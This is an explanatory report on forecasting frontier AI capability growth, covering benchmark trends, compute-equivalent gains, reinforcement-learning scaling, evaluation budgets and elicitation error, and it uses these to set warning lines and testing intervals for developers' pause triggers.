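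Capabilities also improved without a new product release, and a trend plotted against release dates leaves out such gains. AISI found that a later version of Mythos Preview was better than the first at attacking its cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks. The later version finished a 32-step attack called The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. In 3 of 10 attempts, it finished a second range, Cooling Tower, which no model had solved before.

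In December 2026 AISI reported results on a harder range, Zero Energy, which has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in every completed run, while OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) titled its response *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), but cautioned that AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards and that the results are not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. The results also can't show whether the trend has steepened, because a pass-or-fail test will produce a jump even when the underlying skill grows steadily.

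### Smooth averages and sudden jumps

While scores on individual tests jumped, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into a single score, rose at a steady rate. The research group Epoch AI, which produces the index, puts its growth at 14 points a year since late 2024, and OpenAI's own version gives 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

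The index correlates well with time horizons. Naam points out in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that, among the models METR has tested, a rise of about five points has gone with a doubling of the 80 percent horizon. At 14 to 16.4 points a year, the horizon would double every 3.7 to 4.3 months, close to what METR and AISI found by testing models on tasks.

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 followed a very different trend. This test puts a model into an unfamiliar game-like environment without instructions and checks whether it can work out the rules and the goal. Human testers solve essentially all of the environments. When ARC Prize, the nonprofit behind the test, released it in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5 percent. Claude Opus 5 scored 30 percent in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent in September.

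Those scores come from ARC Prize's standard set-up, which is the same for all developers' models. GPT-6 Astra also scored 99.9 percent in a different set-up. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* explains that the standard set-up deletes the model's reasoning after every move, while the other lets the model keep it. The comparison with March has to use the standard score of 62.7 percent, but the 37-point gap shows how much a test can understate what a model can do. ARC Prize's president called the result a "meaningful step change", as Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports.

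Progress can be steady overall and sudden on individual tests, because averaging hides jumps. If 20 tests each stay at zero until a particular month and then jump to 100 percent, with one test jumping each month, the average rises by exactly 5 points a month. Epoch's index is more complex than an average, but it smooths out jumps in the same way. A forecaster who extends the line can say how many tests will probably jump over the next year, but not which ones.

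A steady rise in the index is therefore weak evidence that any one dangerous ability will arrive gradually. The index is more useful for spotting a change in the general pace of progress. If it starts to rise faster than 14 to 16 points a year, a developer has reason to test more often, even if the results of its own danger tests have not changed.

### When models outgrow the test

A capability trend can be measured only while models still fail some of the tasks. METR estimates a model's 50 percent horizon by fitting a curve to find the task length at which its success rate drops to one half. If a model completes nearly every task, the data don't show that drop, and the estimate has to be extrapolated. When METR added Mythos Preview to its tracker in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on the current tasks. Estimates below that limit were also imprecise. For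 Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of the confidence interval was 2.3 times the estimate.

AISI's tasks reached the limit of what they could measure at about the same time. The longest takes an expert 12 hours. Without the limit of 2.5 million tokens, models succeeded so often that AISI couldn't calculate a horizon, which is partly why it kept the limit. AISI acknowledges that the limit understates what the models can do. In its experiments on whole networks, it allowed up to 100 million tokens, and performance would probably have kept improving beyond that.

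A test ceiling is a serious failure for a pause trigger because models reach it just as they become dangerous. The developer can then no longer tell how far a model is above the warning line, and it loses the most recent points on the trend, which it needs most for a forecast.

Longer tasks would extend the measurable range, but they are slow to make. Of the 31 tasks in METR's January set that take eight hours or more, people had completed only 5 under timed conditions, and the other times are estimates. Extending the range from 16 hours to 40 adds about 1.3 doublings, or roughly five months of progress at the current pace. If a team spent half a year building such tasks, models might be able to complete them by the time they were ready. Testing also takes METR at least one to two weeks per model, and in August 2026 its tracker still had no time horizon for GPT-5.5.

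Until new tasks are ready, a forecaster can estimate time horizons from a general index. Naam reports that Benjamin Todd, founder of the nonprofit 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's internal version of the index to estimate that the strongest available models could do tasks of 30 to 40 hours. METR's own update put them at about a work week. The agreement is encouraging, but it is a single case, and the method works only if the index and the horizon keep the relation they had among older models.

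### Tests with clear answers and work without them

Time-horizon tasks are also limited to work that a program can score, and making the tasks longer doesn't remove this limit. In November METR added more open-ended work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

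Naam argues that this makes the trend badly misleading as a guide to real work. OpenAI and Google have published how often their agents succeed on tasks their own researchers give them. After adjusting OpenAI's figure for unclear requests and faulty tools, Naam estimates that agents succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's trend are 33 and 41 times as long. Naam also finds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly from June to October than the trend implied.

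Measuring progress at lower success rates gives less reason for scepticism. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that agents completed 23 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks in March 2026 and 46 percent in October. On four-to-eight-hour tasks, success rose from 13 to 35 percent. Because the October agents did better on the longer tasks than the March agents did on the shorter ones, the length of task that agents could complete at a 23 percent success rate more than doubled in seven months. OpenAI warns that its staff may have changed the kind of work they give to agents, which could have raised or lowered the figures.

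The success rate to watch depends on the danger. An employer who wants to hand over a job cares about success rates of 80 percent or more. An attacker who can retry after each failure may be content with 20 percent, so a developer that waits for reliable performance would react too late. Cyberattacks resemble METR's tasks more than research does, because an intruder can tell at once whether an attack has worked. Naam's criticism is therefore stronger against forecasts of AI that automates research than against forecasts of AI that breaks into networks.

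### The record of human forecasters

Human forecasters can account for things that a fitted trend line leaves out, such as a new training method or a benchmark on which models are close to the maximum score. Even so, the record so far suggests that they often misjudge the pace of progress.

The most widely discussed forecast is AI 2027, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. Its chart of time horizons curved upwards even on a logarithmic scale, so each doubling took less time than the last. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys panels of subject experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions). The table also includes extrapolations of METR's and AISI's trends, which neither organisation offered as predictions.

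| Forecast | Date made | Outcome | Size of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute: an AI wins gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, in 2030 (experts) or 2035 (superforecasters) | 2022 | July 2025 | 5 and 10 years late |
| Forecasting Research Institute: an AI matches a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving, in 2030 or later | winter 2024–25 | Testers found that OpenAI's o3 had probably done so by April 2025 | nearly 5 years late, or more |
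| AI 2027: 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, by the end of August 2025 | April 2025 | about 75% | 10 points too high |
| AI 2027: 80% horizon of 4 hours by the end of 2025 | April 2025 | Mythos Preview, spring 2026 | a few months early |
| AI 2027: tasks lasting months by late 2026 | April 2025 | about a work week | at least 4 times too long |
| Greenblatt: 50% horizon of 8 hours by August 2025, as a plausible fast case | early 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 3.5 times too long |
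| METR's seven-month trend, extended from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to November 2025: 2.4 hours | March 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.2 times too short |
| AISI's eight-month trend: eight-hour cyber tasks by about the end of 2028 | November 2025 | by May 2026 | about 2.5 years late |

AI 2027 predicted faster progress than occurred on every measure in the table. The best score on SWE-bench Verified was about 64 percent when the scenario came out. The scenario predicted a gain of about 21 points, but the actual gain was 11, roughly half the predicted pace. A commenter in tdo's thread took GPT-5's 25-minute horizon as strong evidence against the upward-curving line. Greenblatt, a researcher who had seen good arguments for very fast progress in 2025, similarly concluded in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) that progress was somewhat faster than the historical rate but had brought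 no very large jumps.

More than a year later, forecasters were revising toward faster progress. In November 2026 METR estimated that the pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) described this as several months ahead of AI 2027's schedule. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo said the "intelligence explosion" in the scenario seemed to be coming in 2027 after all. AI 2027 overestimated how fast test scores would rise, but it may prove to have underestimated how much AI speeds up its own development.

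The rows are too few, and too different from one another, to rank forecasting methods. People also remember striking misses better than ordinary successes. Still, the expert panels missed by years, while the forecasts that started from a trend mostly missed by months or by a small multiple. The panels' misses were also all in the direction of predicting skills too late, which is the dangerous error for a pause trigger, since a developer that expected a skill in 2030 would have had no reason to prepare for it in 2025. AI 2027's errors would only have led a developer to prepare too early.

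Forecasts that look years ahead, like the panels', are useful for deciding which tests to build first, but a forecast trigger needs predictions over a much shorter period. Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked professional forecasters when models would do well on the tests for dangerous abilities in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024), and the median answers ranged from 2025 to 2029. Before each training run, a developer could ask such a panel how likely the next model is to pass a particular test. It would learn the result within months, and after several models it would know whether its forecasters tend to be early or late, and by how much.

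## Accounting for gains that do not come from larger training runs

A trend across released models includes every kind of improvement, but a buffer stated in training compute covers only improvement from larger runs. A developer can also raise a finished model's score by fine-tuning it, writing better prompts, connecting it to tools, or letting it work longer on each task. Unless someone converts these post-training gains into compute, a model can use up its whole buffer while its recorded training compute barely changes. For this reason, some policies count months of fine-tuning as well as compute.

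### Converting improvements into training compute

The standard way to make the conversion comes from Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They reviewed published techniques of five kinds: tools, prompts, scaffolding (programs that organise a model's work, for example by splitting a job among copies of it), methods of choosing among many answers, and better data for fine-tuning. The original papers had used different tests, so the team expressed each improvement as a compute-equivalent gain:

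CEG = C′ / C

C is the training compute of the model that uses the technique, and C′ is the training compute a similar model would need to reach the same score without it. For example, a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion parameters, given a few solved examples in its prompt, beat the 13-billion version without examples on questions about a conversation. Both had trained on the same amount of text, so training compute was proportional to size, and the gain, C′/C, was 13/6.7, or about 2.

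Compute grows by multiplication, so the share of a buffer that a gain uses up is a ratio of logarithms. For a fourfold buffer, that share is ln(CEG)/ln(4), where CEG is the compute-equivalent gain.

| Technique | Test | Compute-equivalent gain | Share of a fourfold buffer | Cost of running the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A few solved examples in the prompt | questions about a conversation | about 2 | 50% | 5 to 50 times higher |
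| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific text | school maths problems | about 5 | 116% | unchanged |
| Asking the model to reason step by step | school maths problems | about 9 | 158% | up to 10 times higher |
| A second model picks the best of 100 answers | school maths problems | over 26 | over 235% | 200 times higher |

Most of the gains in the review were more than fivefold and some were more than twentyfold, so a typical technique from 2023 would have used up a fourfold buffer by itself. The techniques were also cheap to add, since fine-tuning usually took less than 1 percent of the original training compute and sometimes less than 0.01 percent. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-4's training compute cost $50 million, so those shares come to $500,000 and $5,000. Someone who stole the weights could afford that, as could many of the customers whom a developer allows to fine-tune a model.

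The individual figures are rough. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and could compare only models that other researchers had tested, so many of their figures are lower bounds. Researchers also tend to publish the tests on which their technique does best. A large gain can mean that extra compute hardly helps on that test, which makes any improvement equivalent to an enormous increase in compute. One estimate for competition mathematics was 1.2 million times the training compute, and the team suspected that its formula had broken down. When they recalculated the gains from step-by-step reasoning with data from newer models, the gains were smaller. Many techniques also help with only one kind of task. Giving a model a calculator, a search engine and a translator was equivalent to more than 20 times the training compute on factual questions and arithmetic, but did not help with translation.

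These numbers are now mainly of historical interest because testers use most of the techniques by default. A developer shouldn't add a gain of 9 for step-by-step reasoning to the score of a model that already reasons step by step. Today, a technique uses up the buffer if nobody had applied it when the developer ran its tests.

The largest such technique since 2023 is the training method behind reasoning models. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that it lets a developer reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training compute (the compute for the main training run). Epoch AI calls this estimate rough and says it depends on the test. On a log scale, a tenfold gain is 166 percent of a fourfold buffer.

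Zhang and colleagues found the same dependence when they compared raw models with finished ones. On MMLU-Pro, which mostly tests knowledge, raw models scored close to the best finished models of the same compute. On hard mathematics and instruction following, they scored far below them. A buffer for cyberattacks therefore probably needs more room for post-training gains than a buffer for weapons knowledge.

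### GPT-5 and the gap between compute and ability

GPT-5 outperformed its predecessor, GPT-4.5, on many useful tasks, but Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained it with less compute. Until about September 2024, developers typically used 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for everything afterwards. In Epoch AI's illustration, GPT-4.5 cost about $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train. With the new methods, OpenAI could get the same performance from $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training. OpenAI then put more into post-training the smaller model, because doing the same with a model of GPT-4.5's size would have taken more time and experiments than it could spare.

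OpenAI doesn't publish its training compute, so these figures are outside estimates, and they cover only the final training run. OpenAI's total spending on R&D compute was about $5 billion in 2024 and was projected to reach $9 billion in 2025.

GPT-5 was an extreme case of a wider pattern. According to Epoch AI, most of the leading models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4, including OpenAI's o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, used less than three times its training compute. The time horizon METR measured rose 17-fold from GPT-4 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but a developer required to test only after each fourfold increase in raw compute would not have had to test again.

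Effective compute is supposed to account for gains that do not come from larger training runs, but a developer has to test a model trained with a new method to measure how much the method adds. If the developer also uses the compute count to decide when to test, it can correct the count only after running the tests that the corrected count should have triggered. The developer can avoid this problem by testing whenever it adopts a new method, whatever the compute count.

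### Forecasting gains from reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning, the main part of this new post-training, rewards a model for answers that a program verifies as correct. If scores rose predictably with the compute used for this training, a forecaster could extend the curve, as they can for pre-training.

In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (November 2025), Toby Ord estimated how quickly scores rise with more reinforcement learning, using charts OpenAI had published for its first reasoning models. On competition mathematics, 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised o1's score from about 33 to 66 percent, while 100 times as much computation per answer raised it from about 20 to 80 percent. At the first rate, reinforcement learning would need a 10,000-fold increase to match the gain from more computation per answer. Ord found a similar rate in a chart for o3, whose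 score rose from about 26 to 88 percent over the same 10,000-fold increase.

Despite these poor returns, a pause trigger based on total training compute could at first miss gains from reinforcement learning, which began as a tiny part of the total. If a developer increases reinforcement learning from 1 to 10 percent of pre-training compute, total training compute rises by only 9 percent. Ord values that tenfold increase in reinforcement learning at about three times as much computation on every answer, yet it would not set off a trigger that requires a fourfold rise in total compute. Once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pre-training, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5, and the trigger fires. A chart from xAI suggested that its Grok 4 had reached an equal split by July 2025. Ord expected perhaps another jump or two in reasoning before further increases became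 too expensive.

In *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), Epoch AI agreed that much of the benefit of reinforcement learning comes from letting models make good use of longer answers. But it put little weight on the 10,000-fold figure, because OpenAI had removed the numbers from the axes of its original chart and Ord was reading slopes from a few points. The slope also depends on the algorithm. In one published comparison, scores rose more than twice as steeply with one training method as with another, though at much lower compute than o1 or o3 used. Developers had little reason to make reinforcement learning efficient while it used so little compute, and Epoch AI thinks they have probably improved its efficiency considerably since.

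Epoch's index of capabilities kept rising at about the same pace through September 2026, so progress didn't stall after Ord wrote. That can't settle the disagreement, because developers don't say how much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's objection matters more for a pause trigger, because a better algorithm can make the curve steeper without adding any compute. A developer that set its limit on growth from Ord's slope would then underestimate capability gains.

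Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, studied the curves directly, using more than 400,000 hours of processor time. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the early part of a run and used it to predict the rest:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

R is the score after compute C, R₀ is the starting score, A is the level at which the score flattens out, M is the compute at which the score is halfway from R₀ to A, and B sets the steepness. They also found that a method that looks better with little compute can be worse with a lot, so a small-scale comparison of two methods may pick the wrong one.

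Other groups use a simpler formula, in which the score rises by a fixed amount each time the compute doubles. The two are hard to tell apart from early data. In this invented example, both pass exactly through the three measured scores:

| Compute, relative to the largest measured run | S-shaped curve | Fixed gain per doubling | |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 40% | 40% | measured |
| 1/2 | 50% | 50% | measured |
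| 1 | 60% | 60% | measured |
| 2 | 68% | 70% | forecast |
| 4 | 73% | 80% | forecast |
| 8 | 76% | 90% | forecast |

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, using an open model of 14 billion parameters. They fitted both formulas to the first 200 steps of training, where both matched the data almost perfectly, then continued training to step 350, nearly twice the compute. A run trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the fixed gain per doubling, while a run trained on mathematics and some programming flattened out, so the simple formula increasingly overestimated it. The forecasts were reliable for mathematics tests and average scores, but much less so for programming and planning. Khatri's group had checked its forecasts only on problems like those in the training data, which is an easier test.

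On a logarithmic scale, a forecast over a doubling of compute covers half of a fourfold interval between tests. The weak results are for programming and planning, which are also the skills that matter for cyberattacks. A cautious developer can base its upper estimate on the formula that assumes a fixed gain per doubling, since that formula never levels off. The developer still has to refit the curve whenever the training method changes.

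A developer also cannot assume that training on harmless problems leaves other abilities unchanged. Cheng and colleagues trained Alibaba's Qwen and Google's Gemma on the same mathematics problems, and the two models' scores moved in opposite directions on many tests outside mathematics. On a planning task called BoxNet, Qwen's success rate per attempt rose from 3.8 to 9.9 percent, and the share of problems it solved at least once in 1,024 attempts rose from 34 to 51 percent. Sampling Qwen 1,024 times per problem before the training would therefore have missed at least a third of the problems it could solve afterward.

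Longer-range forecasts exist for simpler systems. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) reports accurate predictions for game-playing agents with up to 100 times more training compute. Elo ratings, which rate players relative to one another, were much easier to predict than the agents' average reward. The study covered two game environments and no language models, so it only weakly suggests that a better choice of score might extend forecasts for language models too.

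### Computation at use

A model does better when it can work longer, so a single score describes its performance at only one budget. Users choose the budget after release, and that budget can be far larger than the one the developer tested.

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, measured for AISI how inference compute affects evaluation results. They gave six models from OpenAI and Anthropic much larger token budgets than usual and let them submit answers repeatedly, giving credit if any answer was right.

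| Test | What it covers | Usual budget per attempt | Larger budget | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | expert knowledge in many fields | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath | expert-level mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| TerminalBench | tasks on a computer's command line | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro | real software engineering | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
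| HealthBench | medical questions | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The two software tests gained little partly because their budgets less than doubled, but the medical test gained almost nothing from a 625-fold budget increase. The FrontierMath result is based on only 12 problems, and the gain varied widely between models.

In AISI's cybersecurity tests, all ten models were still improving on a set of 71 short hacking challenges when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens. Three of the five models that attempted The Last Ones, the 32-step network attack, were still improving at 100 million tokens.

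Ord cites two earlier estimates that using 1,000 times as much compute to run a model has about the same effect as using 100 times as much to train it. At that rate, using eight times as many tokens is equivalent to a fourfold increase in training compute. If a developer tests its model at 1 million tokens and an attacker uses 8 million, the attacker has used up a fourfold buffer without changing the model. The rate is rough (one of the estimates comes from board games), and the medical test shows that it is close to zero on some tasks.

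Small changes in an agent's budget can also change its measured capability. *CyberGym-E2E* (2026), a benchmark of complete cybersecurity tasks, limits how much an agent may spend on each task. Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on 11.0 percent of tasks with a $5 limit and 19.2 percent with a $10 limit, so a warning threshold of 15 percent would have been crossed only at the higher limit. Because its tokens cost more than other models', it performed poorly at low limits but best when the limit was high enough.

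A warning line therefore needs a stated budget, and the right budget depends on which attackers the developer is worried about. McFadyen and colleagues note that the high end of the curve shows what well-funded attackers could do, and the low end shows what people with little money could do. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls by a factor of five to ten a year. For example, scoring about 27 percent on FrontierMath took 43 million output tokens with o4-mini in April 2025 and about 5 million with GPT-5.2 that December. Most of this decline comes from newer models, so an attack that is too expensive for criminals this year may be affordable next year.

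### Estimating what a test misses

Elicitation error is the difference between the score a model gets in a test and the one it would get with the best available effort. In the timing condition, it is the quantity u, which is subtracted from the buffer. Testers can't observe it directly because nobody knows the best possible score, but they can look for signs that it is large.

One check is to raise the token budget until the score stops rising. McFadyen and colleagues measure the remaining growth at the largest budget as

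growth = (score at the full budget − score at half the budget) / log₁₀(2)

which gives points per tenfold increase in tokens. They treat less than 1 point as nearly flat. If a model scores 40 percent at 25 million tokens and 43 percent at 50 million, the result is 3/0.301, or about 10 points, and the test has clearly not found the limit. A flat curve is weaker evidence, because a different set-up might start it rising again.

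Testers also look at how failed runs ended. If most ran out of tokens, the token limit may have caused the failures. But *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes a model that ran out of tokens on about 81 percent of the tasks it failed in Cybench, a set of hacking problems. Raising its budget from 2.5 to 5 million tokens made almost no difference. Testers can use the records of long runs to calculate what a model would have scored with fewer tokens, but they have to run it again to learn what it would do with more.

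Feedback can matter as much as budget. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated attempts added 25.2 points when testers told the models whether each answer was right, and 9.3 points when they didn't. Someone breaking into a network can usually tell whether an attempt worked, so a test that withholds this feedback will tend to understate the danger. But for a user who can't check the answers, a score that credits any correct attempt overstates how useful the model is.

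An estimate of the gap from one model doesn't carry over safely to the next. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models stopped improving at fairly modest budgets, while the newer ones generally kept improving at larger ones. Davidson and colleagues also noticed that larger models often gain more from post-training techniques. A developer that reused last year's estimate would probably set its buffer too small.

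Retesting old models would at least show how large past errors were. Davidson and colleagues recommended tracking how much the best techniques add over time as a guide to the size of safety buffers. Suppose a model scored 20 percent on a hacking test a year ago and scores 35 percent with today's tools and prompts, and each doubling of effective compute adds about 5 points on that test. The original test then understated the model by three doublings, or a factor of eight. A fourfold buffer covers only two doublings, so it would have been one doubling too small. The eightfold figure includes only techniques discovered so far, so the developer should treat it as a minimum.

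## Setting the buffer and the interval between tests

A developer learns how much its tests tend to miss by retesting old models. To set a warning line, it also has to choose an interval between tests, a response time and a limit on growth. The first policies, from 2023 and 2024, specified how often to test and how much room to leave. Later versions mostly leave both to the developer's judgment.

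### What the policies require

Anthropic (2023) promised to test its models at every fourfold interval, even in the middle of a training run, and also every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and tools. It made the sixfold buffer larger than the interval so that training could continue during testing. It gave no reason for choosing a fourfold interval.

A sixfold buffer with tests at every fourfold increase in effective compute leaves a factor of 1.5 for the response. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, a rate that version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses as an illustration, a 1.5-fold increase takes about two months. That is enough time for a month of tests and a month of deciding what to do.

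During a large training run, compute grows by the same factor in much less time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer trains a model on 16 times the compute of the last one it tested, at a steady pace over 100 days. The run reaches four times the old compute on day 25 and six times on day 37, so the developer has 12 days between the two. If tests begun on day 25 take a month and training continues, the model will have had almost nine times the old compute by the time the results arrive.

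The sixfold buffer also had to cover post-training gains. A fivefold gain would use up 90 percent of it, and most of the gains that Davidson and colleagues reviewed were larger.

In its first Frontier Safety Framework, published in May 2024, Google DeepMind planned to re-evaluate models after every sixfold increase in compute and every three months of fine-tuning (Albergotti, 2024, *Google DeepMind launches new framework to assess the dangers of AI models*). The company roughly estimated that a sixfold increase in effective compute means a model 2 to 2.5 times as large. A forum post, *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious*, summarised the company's safety buffer as at least sixfold. If it were exactly sixfold, a model just under the warning line at one test would reach the capability threshold just as the next test began. The developer would have no time to respond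 unless it stopped training during the tests.

Anthropic dropped its sixfold buffer in October 2024. According to the change log in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the science of evaluations was not mature enough to determine precisely how large a buffer should be. Anthropic kept the fourfold interval but replaced the three-month interval with six months of accumulated post-training improvements, because testing every three months had left its teams too little time to test thoroughly and improve their methods.

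In place of the buffer, Anthropic required a written case that a model was far enough below each threshold. Under version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the case had to show that the model was unlikely to reach a threshold without surprising advances in widely available post-training techniques. Testers also had to forecast informally how much the results would improve before the next round of testing. If Anthropic couldn't make the case, it would act as though the model had passed the threshold. That rule is cautious, but outsiders can't check a buffer with no stated size, and the forecasts were too rough for Anthropic to rely on.

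Other developers also mix fixed intervals with judgment. METR's comparison of December 2025 quotes several of their rules:

- Naver, a South Korean company, aims to test every three months, or sooner if performance has increased sixfold.
- Microsoft checks its models during and after pre-training, before release, and at least every six months.
- Under version 2 of its framework, OpenAI assesses each new frontier model it plans to release, and picks a checkpoint during development to assess if its forecasts suggest a severe risk before then.
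- G42, an Emirati company, presumes that a model is below a threshold if it scores lower on public benchmarks than another organisation's model that testers have found to be safely below.

G42's rule is cheap, but it depends on the public benchmarks tracking the dangerous ability.

Google DeepMind has since moved away from fixed multiples. Under version 3.0 of its framework (September 2025), it assesses the first external release of a new model, and later versions if they have meaningful new abilities or perform materially better. In April 2026 it added "tracked capability levels" below its critical ones. According to an outside analysis, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, reaching a tracked level triggers an assessment and protections proportionate to the risk. A tracked level therefore works as a warning line, but the developer still has to show that this level is far enough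 below the critical one.

The most demanding procedure is METR's template, *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*. A developer tests at every fourfold increase in effective compute and at least every six months, though these numbers are illustrative and developers can change them. It fits scaling laws to its results on the dangerous tasks, estimates how much further it can safely scale, and sends the case to an outside organisation for approval. It may not train beyond the approved amount. Anthropic also promised in 2023 to forecast its models' abilities before each training run, but only to inform its executives and board, not to limit the run as in METR's template.

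| Policy | When the developer tests | Room below the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 (September 2023) | every 4× effective compute and every 3 months | 6× effective compute |
| Google DeepMind 1.0 (May 2024) | every 6× effective compute and every 3 months of fine-tuning | at least 6×, in a critic's summary |
| Anthropic 2.0 to 2.2 (October 2024 to May 2025) | every 4×, or after 6 months of post-training improvements | a written case that the model is far enough below |
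| OpenAI, version 2 (2025) | before release, and during development if forecasts justify it | no fixed number |
| Google DeepMind 3.1 (April 2026) | first release, and later versions with material gains | tracked levels below the critical ones |
| METR's template | every 4× and at least every 6 months | an approved limit on the next scale-up |
| Anthropic 3.0 (February 2026) | no fixed interval, but a public risk report every 3 to 6 months | no fixed number |

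### What the EU Code of Practice adds

Developers who sign the European Union's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under the passages METR quotes, signatories run quick tests at trigger points they define themselves. These points can depend on time, training compute, stage of development, who has access to the model, how much computation it may use to answer, or what tools it has. Anthropic's 2023 policy used only time and effective compute. Under the Code, a signatory could also retest when it gives users a larger token budget.

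A signatory carries out a full assessment before putting a model on the EU market, and again if it has reason to think its case for the model's safety no longer holds. For its most capable models, it sends the EU's AI Office an updated report at least every six months.

The Code also requires a signatory to define measurable tiers for each risk, usually levels of ability, including at least one that the model has not reached. When the signatory judges whether a risk is acceptable, it has to leave a safety margin for improvements after the assessment, tests that understate the model's abilities, and safeguards that fail. It also has to estimate when it will have a model beyond the highest tier it has reached so far. The estimate can be a range of dates or a set of probabilities, but the signatory has to explain its assumptions.

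The Code does not specify the size of the margin. Two of the margin's three allowances match terms in the timing condition, with g × (C + R) covering later improvement and u covering understatement. A signatory could therefore use the condition to justify its margin, and a regulator could ask what growth rate the signatory used.

### A worked example

This example uses AISI's February 2026 estimate of a 4.7-month doubling time for cyber tasks, and all the other numbers are invented. A developer sets its capability threshold at a 50 percent time horizon of 40 hours. It tests every six months, and a pause takes effect two months after a round of tests begins. In the worst case, a model scores just under the warning line and keeps improving for eight months before a pause takes effect.

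Time horizons grow by doubling, so it is easiest to count the buffer in doublings. With C and R as in the timing condition, and T as the doubling time,

warning line = threshold / 2^((C + R)/T)

| Doubling time | Doublings in eight months | Warning line |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 1.0 | 20 hours |
| 4.7 months | 1.7 | about 12 hours |
| 3 months | 2.7 | about 6 hours |

Suppose the developer plans for a doubling every 8 months and sets the line at 20 hours, but the horizon actually doubles every 4.7 months. If a model scores just under 20 hours, the horizon passes the threshold 4.7 months later, more than a month before the next test. It reaches about 48 hours by the time that test starts and 65 hours by the time the pause takes effect.

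That is the worst case, but overshoot would also be common. If the model is equally likely to cross the line at any point between two tests, it passes the threshold before the pause about 55 percent of the time. The developer pauses in time only if the model crosses the line in the last 2.7 months before a test.

Two more errors could add to these. A new training method could double the horizon in one step, on top of the trend, and the tests could measure only two-thirds of the model's real horizon.

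| What happens | Real horizon when the pause takes effect, with the line at 20 hours | Line that would have prevented overshoot |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 8 months, as planned | 40 hours | 20 hours |
| Doubling every 4.7 months | 65 hours | 12 hours |
| The same, plus a twofold jump | 130 hours | 6 hours |
| The same, plus tests that miss a third | 195 hours | 4 hours |

With all three errors, the pause takes effect when the model can do tasks that take a person more than a month of work. No single error is extreme, but their effects multiply. A twofold jump is also small compared with the jump that put Mythos Preview far above AISI's trend for cyber tasks.

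A four-hour line is in the range of one Anthropic has used, though it may look excessive for a 40-hour threshold. In 2025, Anthropic set a checkpoint below its thresholds for AI research: the ability to do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. If a model reached it, Anthropic would start testing for the full thresholds and aim to have stronger security in place or nearly in place.

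### What each remedy costs

The developer can shorten the interval between tests, respond faster, stop training while it tests, or improve the tests. The table shows how much each change would raise the four-hour line, assuming a doubling every 4.7 months. The figures also allow for the twofold jump and, except where noted, for tests that miss a third.

| Change to the plan | Highest safe warning line |
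|---|---|
| No change | 4.1 hours |
| Respond in one month instead of two | 4.8 hours |
| Stop all work on the model while testing | 5.5 hours |
| Make the tests find the model's full ability | 6.1 hours |
| Test every three months | 6.4 hours |
| Test every month | 8.6 hours |
| Test every month and respond in one month | 9.9 hours |

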